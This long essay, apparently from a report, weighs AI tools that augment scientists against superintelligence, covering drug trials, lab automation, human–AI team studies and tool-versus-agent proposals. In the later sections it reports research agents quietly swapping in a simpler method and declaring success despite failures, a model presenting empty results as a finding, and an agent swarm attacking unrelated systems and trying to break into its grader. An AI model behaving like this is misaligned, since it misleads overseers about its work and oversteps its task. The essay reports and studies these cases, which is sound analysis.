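One of the most advanced cases is rentosertib, a drug for a fatal scarring of the lungs. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the target and help design the molecule, and says it had a candidate within about 18 months, perhaps three years faster than usual. In a 12-week trial with 71 patients, lung capacity rose by an average of 98 milliliters in the group on the highest dose and fell by 20 in the placebo group. Each group had fewer than 20 patients, so a larger trial is needed to show how well the drug works. Another company, Recursion, dropped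 one of its leading AI-discovered drugs in 2025 when early signs of benefit didn't last.

Human teams used specialized tools to produce these drugs, so the drugs are evidence for the augmentation route. They provide little evidence about what a much more capable general system could do.

### Connecting AI to the laboratory

AI scientists can't finish many projects in biology unless people or machines carry out their experiments. Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025) describes an early attempt in which OpenAI's model proposed changes to molecular cloning, a routine way to copy a piece of DNA by putting it into bacteria. People carried out the experiments and reported the results to the model, which then suggested further changes. OpenAI said the best version was 79 times as efficient as the original.

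In early 2026, OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory. The model tried more than 36,000 mixtures for making a protein outside living cells and lowered the cost by 40 percent. Like cloning, this problem has a clear score and quick results.

In 2025, Robin, an AI research system from the nonprofit FutureHouse, proposed treating a common cause of blindness with ripasudil, an existing eye drug. Robin also suggested the experiments and analyzed the data, while people did the lab work. The drug had the desired effect on cells in a dish, but clinical trials are still needed to show whether it helps patients.

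Robots can speed up experiments, but the results still have to be interpreted correctly. In 2023, researchers in Berkeley reported that their robotic laboratory, A-Lab, had made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days. Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues reexamined the data and concluded that none of the 41 was new. The software had misread some X-ray patterns and counted known materials as new ones. A-Lab had sped up the bench work so much that errors in interpreting the results became the main problem.

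Biology is hard to automate. Jacob Kimmel, who runs the biotechnology company NewLimit, told Transformer that laboratory work depends on many small decisions based on faint signals, and that no robot can match the human hand. It may take years or decades to build machines that can handle a wriggling mouse pup. A superintelligence might design better robots, but somebody would still have to build and test them.

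### Javorsky's case against waiting for superintelligence

In *How AI Can, and Can't, Cure Cancer* (2026; also known as *AI vs Cancer*), Emilia Javorsky argues that outdated regulation, bad incentives and a lack of good data hold back cancer research, rather than a lack of intelligence. Javorsky is a physician who directs a program at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against racing to build superintelligence.

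Javorsky contrasts biology with chess and physics, which have known rules. A computer can't work out from first principles how a tumor will behave, so scientists have to measure it. But hospitals keep records mainly for billing, and the United States has no shared national collection of cancer genetics and images. By her figures, up to 70 percent of biomedical findings fail to replicate, so an AI that learns from published papers will learn their errors too.

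She complains that the FDA still works largely within a framework it designed in 1962 for one drug, one disease and one average result. A drug that works very well in 30 percent of patients can fail because it does nothing for the rest.

Antibiotics are Javorsky's main example of bad incentives. Doctors use new ones sparingly so that bacteria don't become resistant, which leaves little profit for the company that paid for the trials. In 2020, researchers reported using AI to discover the antibiotic halicin, but patients still can't get it. Javorsky attributes this to the market. But halicin's early success was in mice, and most drugs that work in mice fail in people, so lack of profit may not be the only obstacle.

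Javorsky's broadest evidence is that medical knowledge has grown far faster than the number of cures. By some estimates, the time it takes medical knowledge to double fell from 50 years in the 1950s to 73 days by 2020. Five-year survival for esophageal cancer, which killed her father, rose only from 20 percent to 21.9 percent in 14 years.

She overstates the case when she describes cancer deaths and drug approvals as largely flat. The American Cancer Society found that the age-adjusted US cancer death rate fell by about a third between 1991 and 2022, partly because fewer people smoke. The FDA approved about twice as many new drugs a year in 2015–2024 as in 2000–2009. Estimates of how fast knowledge doubles also reflect rapid growth in the number of papers, which doesn't mean anyone reasons better. Still, drug approvals have grown much more slowly than the number of papers.

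Other critics of the AI companies don't entirely agree that intelligence is plentiful. The oncologist Vinay Prasad ranks weak science ahead of regulation as the main reason there aren't more cures. He argues that scientists don't understand many diseases or have been misled by flawed results. In *F Cancer*, Marcus agrees with much of Javorsky's essay but thinks medicine also needs a deeper kind of AI than today's.

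Javorsky wants more money for specialized AI tools and better data. She points out that the National Cancer Institute's 2025 budget was $7.2 billion, or 1.3 percent of the $540 billion that companies were expected to spend on superintelligence in 2026. But most of the $540 billion comes from investors who hope to profit from AI in general. If they stopped funding superintelligence, they might put very little of that money into cancer research.

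### Could greater intelligence get around the limits?

Critics usually reply that Javorsky underestimates what a superintelligence would do. It could choose more informative experiments, find patterns in neglected data, build better instruments and simulate processes that are too slow to measure. It might also find ways to test drugs in fewer patients or less time.

Simulation is the most ambitious of these ideas. Melissa Du's *The Scientist and the Simulator* distinguishes AI that reasons about text from AI that learns to predict a physical system. Calculating a system's behavior directly from the laws of physics soon becomes impossible as the system grows. Computers can solve the full quantum equations for only tens of atoms, and rougher methods can handle hundreds or millions. A human cell contains about 10 billion protein molecules, and small details can determine whether it becomes cancerous.

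Javorsky says that simulating one person for a week would take longer than the age of the universe, even with enough chips to cover the Earth. This rules out an atom-by-atom simulation, but useful predictions don't always need one. AlphaFold predicts protein structures without following every atom during folding. Google DeepMind's GraphCast forecasts ten days of weather in under a minute because it learned from decades of weather data.

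For most of biology, the equivalent data don't exist. Scientists usually have to kill a cell to measure what is inside it, so they can't watch the same cell change. A better instrument might solve that problem, and intelligence should help design one. But a better instrument can't recover measurements that nobody took, and some new measurements would be slow with any instrument. For example, researchers have to wait for monkeys to grow old to learn what extends their lives.

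Trials are where the reply is strongest, because their length depends on how good the drug is. In a cancer trial that compares survival in two equal groups, researchers need to observe a certain number of deaths before they can trust the result. A standard formula gives

deaths needed ≈ 42 / (ln HR)²

HR is the hazard ratio, the death rate with the drug divided by the death rate without it. The 42 corresponds to a 90 percent chance of detecting a real effect at the usual level of statistical significance. A trial of a much better drug can be much smaller because it needs to record fewer deaths. If a drug cuts the death rate by 20 percent, its HR is 0.8 and the trial needs about 840 deaths. If it halves the death rate, the trial needs only 88.

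The same formula shows the value of knowing which patients will benefit. Suppose a drug halves the death rate in 30 percent of patients and does nothing for the others. Across all patients, the death rate falls by about 15 percent, and a trial needs roughly 1,600 deaths to detect this. If researchers can pick out the patients who will benefit in advance, the trial again needs only 88 deaths, though they would have to screen about three people for each one they enrolled. Picking out these patients requires both intelligence and data that reveal who benefits.

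Amodei expects AI to produce many treatments that work extremely well, and wants regulators to speed them through approval. Ruxandra Teslo, who writes about drug development, objects in Transformer that a drug isn't quicker to prove effective just because it is more likely to work. Judging by the formula, she is only partly right, because the trial can be smaller if the drug has a large effect. But researchers still have to wait five years to learn whether patients stay free of cancer for that long.

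Both Amodei and Teslo want better surrogate endpoints, which are early signs, such as a change in the blood, that stand in for a later outcome. A reliable one could cut the wait for results from years to months. To show that a sign is reliable, researchers need trials that measured both the sign and the final outcome. AI could search existing trials for candidates, but if the right measurements are missing, the first new trials will take as long as they do now.

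Mistakes in medicine can harm patients. The FDA already approves some cancer drugs early based on surrogate endpoints and asks for proof later. Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024) found that, of 46 such approvals with more than five years of follow-up, only 43 percent had shown a clinical benefit in later trials.

### What the COVID-19 vaccines show

The COVID-19 vaccines are the usual example of how fast medicine can move. Chinese researchers published the virus's genome on January 11, 2020, and Moderna and US government scientists finalized their vaccine's design two days later. The first volunteer received a dose on March 16. The final trial, with about 30,000 people, began on July 27, and the FDA authorized the vaccine on December 18.

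Design took two of those 342 days. A superintelligence that designed the vaccine in a second would have brought it forward by two days, if everything else had stayed the same. This supports Javorsky's view that thinking wasn't the bottleneck that year.

It was quick partly because scientists had done much of the thinking earlier. They had worked on mRNA vaccines for more than a decade, as Javorsky told the Center for Humane Technology, and studies of related viruses had taught them how to stabilize the protein the vaccine imitates. The case shows that intelligence adds little once a method is ready, but a superintelligence might have finished the groundwork for that method years sooner.

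The other 340 days of work would also usually have taken far longer. Governments paid companies to manufacture doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. Companies overlapped steps that they normally take in sequence, and regulators reviewed data as they arrived. These measures didn't depend on a great increase in intelligence, and they would work for other diseases if someone paid for them.

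The disease also made the trial fast, because people develop symptoms within about ten days of exposure and infections were common. Moderna had its first clear result after 95 cases, 90 of them in the placebo group. Javorsky says most cancer or Alzheimer's trials need to follow people for five or six years. Money can't shorten that wait, although a good surrogate endpoint could.

An older cancer drug suggests that regulation matters too. According to Reason, Gertrude Elion developed 6-mercaptopurine in 1951, and it was on the market as a leukemia treatment by 1953. The law didn't yet require companies to prove that their drugs worked. But acute leukemia killed quickly and remissions appeared within weeks, so doctors could see an effect sooner than in most cancers. That two-year timeline is therefore a poor guide to what deregulation would achieve today, and the looser rules gave patients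 less protection against useless or harmful drugs.

### Changing the institutions

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly but think that people and organizations will determine how fast its effects are felt. They criticize both those who assume that superintelligence will remove every obstacle and those who treat present institutions as fixed and want AI to fit around them.

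Medicine is the main example Kapoor and colleagues use. Sceptics of the prediction that AI will soon cure nearly all diseases point out that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree, but go on to ask whether drug testing itself can become faster, for instance by doing more of it on computers or by reorganizing regulators. They have only just founded an organization to study such questions, so this is more a research program than a set of findings.

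Some of the caution is justified. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that safety concerns slow the spread of AI in fields such as medicine. They describe a widely used tool from the company Epic that was supposed to warn hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When researchers checked the tool, it had missed two thirds of cases. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, by which time a warning was of little use.

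Several reforms would speed up medicine whether the ideas came from people with tools or from a superintelligence. Better data may be the most valuable, because both routes depend on it. The World Economic Forum (2026) describes a project in which cancer researchers record immunotherapy data in a standard form, contribute early findings and open the collection to others. Journals seldom publish failed experiments, and an AI trained only on successes will have trouble learning what doesn't work. Javorsky would also reward scientists for reporting failures.

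Platform trials test several treatments at once against a shared comparison group, and researchers can add or drop treatments along the way. Britain's RECOVERY trial started in March 2020 and showed by June that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths among COVID-19 patients on ventilators by about a third. The drug had been available for decades, but doctors lacked a large, simple trial. Sharing the comparison group also reduces the number of participants needed. Ten separate trials with 500 people in each group would need 10,000 people, while a platform that tested all ten drugs at once would need 5,500.

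Teslo wants more and faster early trials in people, which would show sooner whether a drug does what animal tests predicted. Javorsky suggests approving drugs conditionally, with a lower bar at first, then testing them in strict trials and quickly withdrawing any that fail. The record of early cancer approvals suggests that the strict trials and quick withdrawals matter at least as much as the lower bar. England's health service already pays a fixed yearly fee for some new antibiotics, however few doses it uses, so companies can earn money from drugs that doctors keep in reserve.

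Trial capacity would matter much more if a superintelligence produced many more good candidates. Governments can start expanding and simplifying trials now, and patients would benefit even if superintelligence never came.

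## Does a scientist working with AI do better than AI alone?

A scientist working with AI does better than AI alone only if the scientist knows something the AI doesn't and can tell when to overrule it. Chess players met this condition for some years after computers surpassed them, but they no longer do. Scientists probably still meet it in open-ended research, where AI alone often designs weak experiments or misreads the results. Direct evidence is scarce because hardly any studies of scientific work compare a human–AI team with the same AI alone.

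### When a second opinion makes things worse

Emami, Willard and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish two standards for a human–AI team. The team achieves augmentation if it does better than the person alone, and complementarity if it also does better than the AI alone. AI tools often meet the first, easier standard. But if speed and quality are all that matter, only complementarity is a reason to keep a person on a task that AI can do.

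Suppose an AI system predicts whether each of 100 materials will be stable, and gets 90 right. A chemist reviews the predictions and reverses 15 of them. Six of the reversals correct mistakes, but the other nine change right predictions to wrong ones. The team ends up with 87 correct predictions, three fewer than the AI alone, even though the chemist caught more than half of the AI's mistakes.

For yes-or-no questions like this one,

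team accuracy = a + (1 − a) × c − a × f

Here a is the AI's accuracy, c is the share of its wrong answers that the person corrects, and f is the share of its right answers that the person wrongly changes. The chemist corrects 60 percent of the wrong answers and wrongly changes 10 percent of the right ones. The table shows what happens if the AI improves and the chemist's rates stay the same.

| AI alone | AI with the chemist | Share of right answers the chemist could spoil and still break even |
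|---|---|---|
| 60 percent | 78 percent | 40 percent |
| 80 percent | 84 percent | 15 percent |
| 90 percent | 87 percent | 6.7 percent |
| 99 percent | 89.7 percent | 0.6 percent |

The chemist raises a poor system's score by 18 points but lowers an excellent system's score by more than 9. A better AI makes fewer mistakes for the chemist to catch and gives more right answers that the chemist could change to wrong ones. The remaining mistakes may also be harder to notice. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, writes that the weaknesses of Anthropic's newest model are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors or hallucinations.

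The chemist can improve the result without being more accurate than the AI overall. Someone who is usually wrong about stability might still know that one batch of measurements came from a faulty instrument. Mistaken doubts also do less harm in research than in this example, because a chemist who doubts a prediction can often test it, and an unnecessary test wastes time without turning a right answer into a wrong one.

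People need to see how an AI reached its answer to overrule it sensibly. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems for automating research, most of them in computing. Developers had released the code for 20 of them, but only nine came with the random seeds or logs that would let someone reproduce a run.

An AI agent could also ask for help when it is unsure. Emami and colleagues gave an agent based on GPT-5-mini, a small model, ten research tasks and a way to ask its user questions. It asked only one question across the ten tasks and otherwise made assumptions. When they told it to ask before every action, it asked 92 questions and its score fell from 0.36 to 0.24. But each question got only an automatic message telling it to continue, so the experiment measured the effect of interrupting the agent without giving it any advice.

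As people rely on AI more, they may also become worse at overruling it, which in the formula means correcting fewer wrong answers, spoiling more right ones, or both. In a study by Shen and Tamkin (2026), cited by Emami and colleagues, programmers who learned an unfamiliar software library with an AI assistant scored 50 percent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 percent for those who learned without one.

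### Chess teams

Chess has the longest record of people and computers working together. A year after losing to Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played a match against Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in which each player could consult a computer. They drew 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid chess a month earlier. Kasparov thought the computers had cancelled out his advantage in calculation. Computers narrowed the gap between the two players, but the match didn't test a player with a computer against a computer alone.

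A 2005 online chess tournament was open to any combination of people and machines. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won using three ordinary computers, finishing ahead of teams with grandmasters. In *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010), Kasparov writes that even Hydra, a chess supercomputer, was no match for a strong player with a laptop. He credits the amateurs' success to their skill in directing their computers. They knew which program to trust in each kind of position, so they could tell when to overrule each one.

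By 2014, human–computer chess teams had only a small advantage over computers playing alone, if they still had one. Kevin Kelly reported in *Wired* that teams won 53 games in that year's Freestyle Battle tournament and computers playing alone won 42. These totals depend partly on how many teams and computers took part. In 2017, a computer playing alone won a similar tournament, the Ultimate Challenge, and the best team came third.

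One tournament can't show exactly when the advantage disappeared, and such events became rare afterwards. Correspondence chess provides some further evidence. Players may use computers and take days over a move, yet nearly all top-level games now end in draws. Either people add almost nothing to the computer's choice, or computers defend so well that even a useful human idea can't win.

In chess, the person and the computer have the same board, rules and goal. Scientists, by contrast, can know things that are in no database, and they decide what counts as a good result. Chess is therefore a poor guide to how long people will remain useful in research, but it shows that a team's advantage can be real but temporary.

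### Experiments with teams

The largest review of the evidence is *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024). It combines 370 comparisons from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The review expresses each difference in standard deviations so that results from different tasks can be averaged.

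| Comparison | Average difference, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Team against people alone | +0.64 |
| Team against whichever was better alone | −0.23 |
| The same, when people were better alone | +0.46 |
| The same, when AI was better alone | −0.54 |
| The same, for tasks that required a decision | −0.27 |
| The same, for tasks that required creating something | +0.19, not clearly different from zero |

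Teams of a person and an AI usually did better than people alone, but on average they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, AI alone was right 73 percent of the time, people alone 55 percent and the team 69 percent. In another, on identifying birds in photographs, AI alone was right 73 percent of the time, people alone 81 percent and the team 90 percent. The results probably differed because people who know more about a task than the AI are also better at telling when it is wrong.

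These results apply only partly to research. In most of the experiments, a person made a decision after seeing an AI's suggestion, and only about a tenth of the comparisons involved creating something. Only three experiments divided the job between the person and the AI, the way a scientist might choose the question and have AI analyze the data. Most of the AI systems were also far weaker than today's.

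Later tests with language models suggest that the problem got worse as AI improved. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 doctors diagnosed written cases. The half with access to GPT-4 scored 76 percent and the half without it scored 74 percent, while GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points higher than the doctors without it. In a second trial, in 2025, GPT-4 raised doctors' scores on treatment decisions by 6.5 points, to about the level of GPT-4 alone. Written cases favor the AI because somebody has already examined the patient and picked out the relevant facts.

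In a study of about 1,300 members of the public, Bean and colleagues compared language models working alone with people using them. Given a full description of a medical case, the models named a relevant condition about 95 percent of the time. People who described the case to the models in their own words identified one less than 35 percent of the time, no better than people who used their usual sources. Some participants left important details out of their descriptions. A scientist who knows something the AI doesn't must likewise realize that it matters and tell the AI.

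People can also defer too much to AI. Dell'Acqua and colleagues designed a problem on which GPT-4 would mislead its users, then gave it to business consultants. About 84 percent of those without AI got the right answer, compared with 60 to 70 percent of those who used it.

A recent study tested a stronger model on peer review, a routine task for scientists. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists rated human and AI reviews of papers from *Nature* and related journals. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored higher overall than the best human reviewer of each paper. AI reviewers made more incorrect points than the best human reviewers, but their correct points were more often important and well supported. About a quarter of the AI reviewers' points were ones no human reviewer had raised. The study didn't test teams, but it suggests that an editor could do better with both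 kinds of review than with either alone, if they can recognize the AI's incorrect points.

### Tests on research itself

In *Beyond Better Ideas*, Chen, Pradhan and colleagues (2026) had 35 teams of students write one-page research proposals on questions in machine learning and language processing, then revise them a week later. Eighteen teams worked with AI and 17 consisted only of people. Human reviewers scored the AI teams' proposals an average of 0.04 points higher on a five-point scale, which is not a clear difference.

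The study was too small to rule out a useful effect. Its 95 percent interval runs from a loss of 0.31 points to a gain of 0.40, which includes the 0.18 points that proposals gained from a week of revision. The two kinds of team also worked on the same question in only one of 20 cases, so the AI teams may have had easier or harder questions. No AI system wrote proposals by itself, so the study can't show whether the students improved on what AI would have done alone.

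The study contains a hint in favor of augmentation. The questionnaires identify 19 people who worked with AI and 31 who worked only with other people, so most of the AI teams probably had one student and most of the others had two. If so, one student with AI did about as well as two students without it. But using AI to judge the proposals could exaggerate its contribution. GPT-4.1 gave 94 percent of the AI-assisted proposals an overall score of at least 4, compared with 76 percent of the others, a much wider gap than human reviewers saw.

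*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to have AI carry out a whole research project in machine learning. Six agents based on Gemini 2.5 Pro developed ideas, planned experiments and evaluated results, and Anthropic's Claude Code wrote the programs and papers. Three of the attempts failed.

In one project, the agent had completed only 1 percent of a long training run when it hit time limits. It then replaced the new method it was supposed to test with a simpler, standard one. In another, the system was ready to test a hypothesis even though its baseline performed 95 percent below the published level, which would have made the comparison meaningless. The agents also tended to announce success despite obvious failures in the results.

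The fourth project produced a paper on why a method for detecting attacks on chatbots fails. It got into Agents4Science, an experimental conference that required AI to be the first author and accepted 48 of 254 papers. Trehan and Chopra estimated that AI had done at least 95 percent of the design, execution and writing. But the remaining work included some of the most important decisions. People picked the idea after consulting researchers who had written earlier papers, noticed meaningless output that the agents had missed, and edited the text to tone down its claims.

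Four projects are too few to estimate a failure rate, and their models date from 2025. That year, the mathematician Timothy Gowers wrote that a language model wasn't yet likely to have the main idea for solving a difficult problem. OpenAI's 722 manuscripts overturned that judgment within a year.

More recently, Epoch AI has tested AI on its own work. In *How close is AI to taking my job*, a researcher gave AI agents three tasks from his job, and they failed all of them. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a larger test in October, in which six models attempted 11 tasks, such as designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning research. Each model got about as much background as a new employee and had one attempt without human help. The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65 percent of the requirements Epoch sets for its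 staff.

That doesn't mean they had done 65 percent of the work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, say they would have rejected or sent back every one of these tasks if an employee had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set too low a limit on the length of other models' answers, so 22 percent of the runs returned nothing. It then reported the empty results as an important finding about the models' abilities. A researcher could have corrected the mistake after checking the setup, but might have published it after reading only the conclusion.

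In November, Epoch tested six newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the standard for employees on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although they score about the same on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analyzing a data center. In the research tasks, models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, so they would have judged poorly when to defer to a colleague.

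These tests show that people can still improve the AI's work, but don't measure how much a team would gain. If an employee needs longer to repair the AI's work than to do the task from scratch, the team is slower than the employee alone. Epoch also wrote the tasks and the standards, so some of the gap may reflect its preferences in style and presentation.

*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Bianchi and colleagues as controlled and reports that the best scientific work came from close collaboration between scientists and AI, while quality fell under full automation. This would be the most direct evidence for teams. The study is probably *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (2025), which covers the conference that accepted Trehan and Chopra's paper. If so, "controlled"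 is too strong, because researchers decided for themselves how much of their papers to leave to AI. Those with more time or expertise may have both collaborated more and written better papers.

### Which human contributions will last?

Bisht and colleagues think that today's AI works well as a "co-scientist" but can't do natural science by itself, and that larger models of the same kind won't fix this. They exclude mathematics from this claim, since a computer can quickly check the answer there. They point to how AI chooses problems, what its training data leave out and how similar its ideas are. Some of these weaknesses look more permanent than others.

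**Choosing problems.** Bisht and colleagues use the example of solid electrolytes, materials that carry charged particles through a battery. An AI system can generate candidates with any property researchers specify, but a scientist has to decide whether the field most needs a material that conducts better, lasts longer or is easier to manufacture. AI draws scientists to topics with plentiful data, and it may also push them toward goals that are easy to measure.

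Choosing a project partly means forecasting whether it will succeed and matter to other researchers. AI can learn to do this from past results, and Bisht and colleagues suggest training it on public reviews of papers and proposals. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) describes an AI reviewer that predicted with 69 percent accuracy whether a leading machine-learning conference would accept a paper. Human reviewers scored 66 percent in a comparable test at another conference. Guessing would score 50 percent, so neither is very good, and judging a finished paper is easier than choosing a project. Still, AI seems to be catching up with human scientists at this kind of forecasting.

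The rest of the decision depends on what people want. No forecast can settle whether a cheaper battery matters more than one that is easier to recycle. AI might learn to predict what the public would choose, but people would still have reason to make the choice themselves, even if they were no better at it than AI.

Humans are better than AI at spotting key findings, which is important now but probably won't last. A 2026 study by Ríos-García and colleagues, cited by Bisht and colleagues, covered more than 25,000 runs by AI agents in eight scientific fields. The agents ignored evidence in 68 percent of the runs, and in only 26 percent they revised a conclusion after a result contradicted it. These are serious faults, but developers can create practice problems with misleading results and reward models for detecting them. Epoch has already removed one chart-making task from its test because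 Fable 5.1 usually does it acceptably on the first try.

A person's ability to catch such errors is valuable in the meantime. Emami and colleagues describe a physicist who used GPT-5 to model how burning spreads through fusion fuel. The physicist noticed that GPT-5 sometimes replaced a full calculation with a rough approximation without flagging it. Cases like this show how an expert can help, but not how often experts miss such substitutions, because researchers tend to publish successful collaborations.

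In 1982, Dan Shechtman saw a pattern in a metal alloy that crystallographers thought was impossible. Bisht and colleagues suspect that an AI trained on the scientific literature would have dismissed it as an error. But many crystallographers dismissed it too, and Shechtman waited 29 years for a Nobel Prize. The field corrected its mistake because one scientist disagreed with the rest, so the average scientist may be no better than AI at seeing past an accepted theory.

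Scientists may therefore have an advantage as a group, because they differ from each other more than AI models do. Bisht and colleagues asked 12 leading models to suggest new hypotheses based on published papers. In materials science, ten suggestions from a single model contained the equivalent of 2.9 distinct ideas. Taking one suggestion from each of ten models raised this only to 3.6. In biology, the figures were 2.6 and 3.1.

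*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* found that pairs of AI reviewers overlapped in 21 percent of the points they raised, compared with 3.1 percent for pairs of human reviewers. Reviewing is only a rough proxy for generating hypotheses, but if hypotheses follow the same pattern, a field would gain more variety from another scientist than from another model.

Developers might reduce this advantage by training models to give more varied answers, and Bisht and colleagues cite early work on how to do so. AI can also go beyond human ideas when it learns from something other than human writing. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess only by playing against itself, and it made sacrifices that surprised grandmasters. Scientists could also lose the advantage if they all take their ideas from the same few models.

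Experienced researchers know which suppliers' chemicals are unreliable, which published procedures need an extra step and which materials other groups have given up on. They rarely write this down, so a larger model trained on the same papers wouldn't learn it. This may be the slowest gap for AI to close, because somebody would have to collect the information one laboratory at a time.

Some of this knowledge is easy to use once somebody records it. In 2016, Raccuglia and colleagues trained a fairly simple program on failed reactions from old laboratory notebooks. It chose conditions that produced new crystals 89 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for experienced chemists. Bisht and colleagues also suggest filming experiments and having experts explain what they see. Manual skill will remain a separate obstacle until robots improve.

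Even if laboratory skill remains scarce for decades, it won't necessarily keep scientists in charge. A person who only carries out experiments chosen by an AI does necessary work but doesn't direct the research. For the augmentation route, laboratory skill matters most when it gives a scientist a reason to change the plan, for example when they notice that a measurement looks suspiciously clean.

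## Can science have the tools without superintelligence, and how does risk change the comparison?

Scientists could keep getting better AI tools while companies hold off building superintelligence, but this probably won't happen by default. Both routes use the same general models, and competition favors systems that need less human direction. A delay would mean giving up a great deal of progress. Whether it would be worthwhile depends mainly on how much it reduces the risk of catastrophe and how far into the future one counts its effects.

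### Will agents replace tools?

Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that people who use only AI tools will lose out to people who use AI agents, partly for economic reasons. By Amdahl's law, if a person accounts for half the delay in a trading firm's decisions, the firm can at most double its speed, however fast its software becomes. As the software improves, the firm gains more by removing the person, even if the software is worse at some parts of the job. Customers also tend to want results rather than advice, as when drivers use a map program because they want to reach a destination.

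Gwern also thinks agents will be more intelligent than tools. An agent can choose which data to learn from, how long to work on a question and which experiment to run next. Researchers who check a clinical trial's results as they come in can often stop after enrolling a fraction of the patients a fixed plan would require, and an agent can apply the same method everywhere. An agent can also limit itself to answering questions, so the best agent should be at least as capable as the best tool, provided it has learned when acting doesn't help.

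Recent models offer some support for this, since companies train agents with the same reinforcement learning that made OpenAI's o3 more capable than GPT-4o. But a scientist can use o3 as a tool by asking it a question and deciding what to do with the answer.

*Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares' book, points out that companies are deliberately building agents because users want them, and that models tend to act more like agents as training makes them more effective, whether or not anyone intends it. *Tools want to become agents* argues that even a pure tool, if asked for the best plan, may recommend using itself, since it is the most capable resource its owner has. For example, a chemist who asked for the fastest way to find a better battery material might be told to let the AI run the laboratory.

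The economic pressure should vary a lot between sciences. If an experiment takes 180 days and a scientist spends two days studying the results, removing the scientist speeds up the project by about 1 percent. In mathematics and AI research, where the machine may finish in hours, the same two days could be most of the project. People are therefore easiest to keep in charge in fields where physical experiments are slow, which excludes AI research.

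### Many services instead of one agent

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) argues that people can get the benefits of superintelligence from comprehensive AI services (CAIS), a large collection of systems that each do a particular task with limits on results, resources and time. A laboratory might use one service to design a protein, another to plan the tests and a third to criticize the plan, so no service needs every skill. When researchers need a service that doesn't exist yet, they use another service to develop it.

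Drexler applies this to AI research too. Services that write code, run experiments and compare designs could speed up the development of better services, so the feedback that Good described doesn't require a single machine that redesigns itself. Drexler also thinks that the more strongly developers optimize a service for its task, the more closely it will keep to that task, because it will have no spare time for anything else. People could test each part separately and have rival systems check each other's work. Those cross-checks would be less reliable if leading models make the same mistakes, as studies of their errors in chemistry and physics suggest.

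A complete set of such services would far exceed people at nearly all intellectual work, so it would amount to a superintelligence in the sense used here. Drexler's proposal separates superintelligence from agency, but it doesn't provide the tools without superintelligence. People would still choose the goals, but they might understand little of how the services achieved them.

Drexler concedes that there is no sharp line between a safe service and a dangerous agent, and that services could combine to behave like an agent without anyone planning it. The services would also make a general agent easier to build, so he expects somebody to build one "unless actively prevented".

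Since 2019, companies have put much of their effort into general models that work as agents, though people often use them roughly as Drexler imagined. OpenAI's agents worked on the Navier–Stokes problem for 88 hours and returned a proof. But agents given a bounded task may still act outside it. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to break into the program that graded them. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal.

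### An AI that explains but doesn't act

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" designed without agency. Neither of its two parts would have a goal to achieve in the world. The first would generate theories that could explain the data and estimate how likely each is to be true. The second would use those theories to answer questions, also with probabilities.

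Bengio and colleagues argue that such a system could still plan research, because predictions are enough to design experiments. For example, two theories of why a drug fails might each have a 50 percent chance of being right. One possible experiment has a 90 percent chance of a positive result if the first theory is right and an 80 percent chance if the second is. A positive result would raise the first theory's probability only to 53 percent. In another experiment, those chances are 90 and 10 percent, and a positive result would raise the first theory's probability to 90 percent. A program without goals can calculate that the second experiment is more informative, and a person can decide whether to run it.

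Bengio and colleagues suggest several ways to prevent agency from emerging. They would fix the training objective in advance and keep it independent of what happens in the real world after the system answers. Users could also ask what would happen in a world where the system didn't exist or had no influence, so that it couldn't make its own predictions come true. They expect the system to become safer with more computing power, because training has a single best solution and more computing power brings the system closer to it.

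This is a research plan that nobody has shown to work at the level of leading models. If Gwern is right that acting improves learning, a Scientist AI would also be less capable than an agent of the same size. A system that only answers questions can still do harm through the people who use it. Gwern notes that a dangerous suggestion may get past a human reviewer, especially if the AI's summary leaves out the drawback, and that people check a tool less as they trust it more.

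The Scientist AI could also help people who use agents by estimating the chance that an agent's proposed action will cause harm and blocking the action if that chance is too high. Another use Bengio and colleagues list is helping researchers build superintelligence more safely. So even this proposal, the most cautious of the technical ones, does not rule out building superintelligence.

### People and AI improving together

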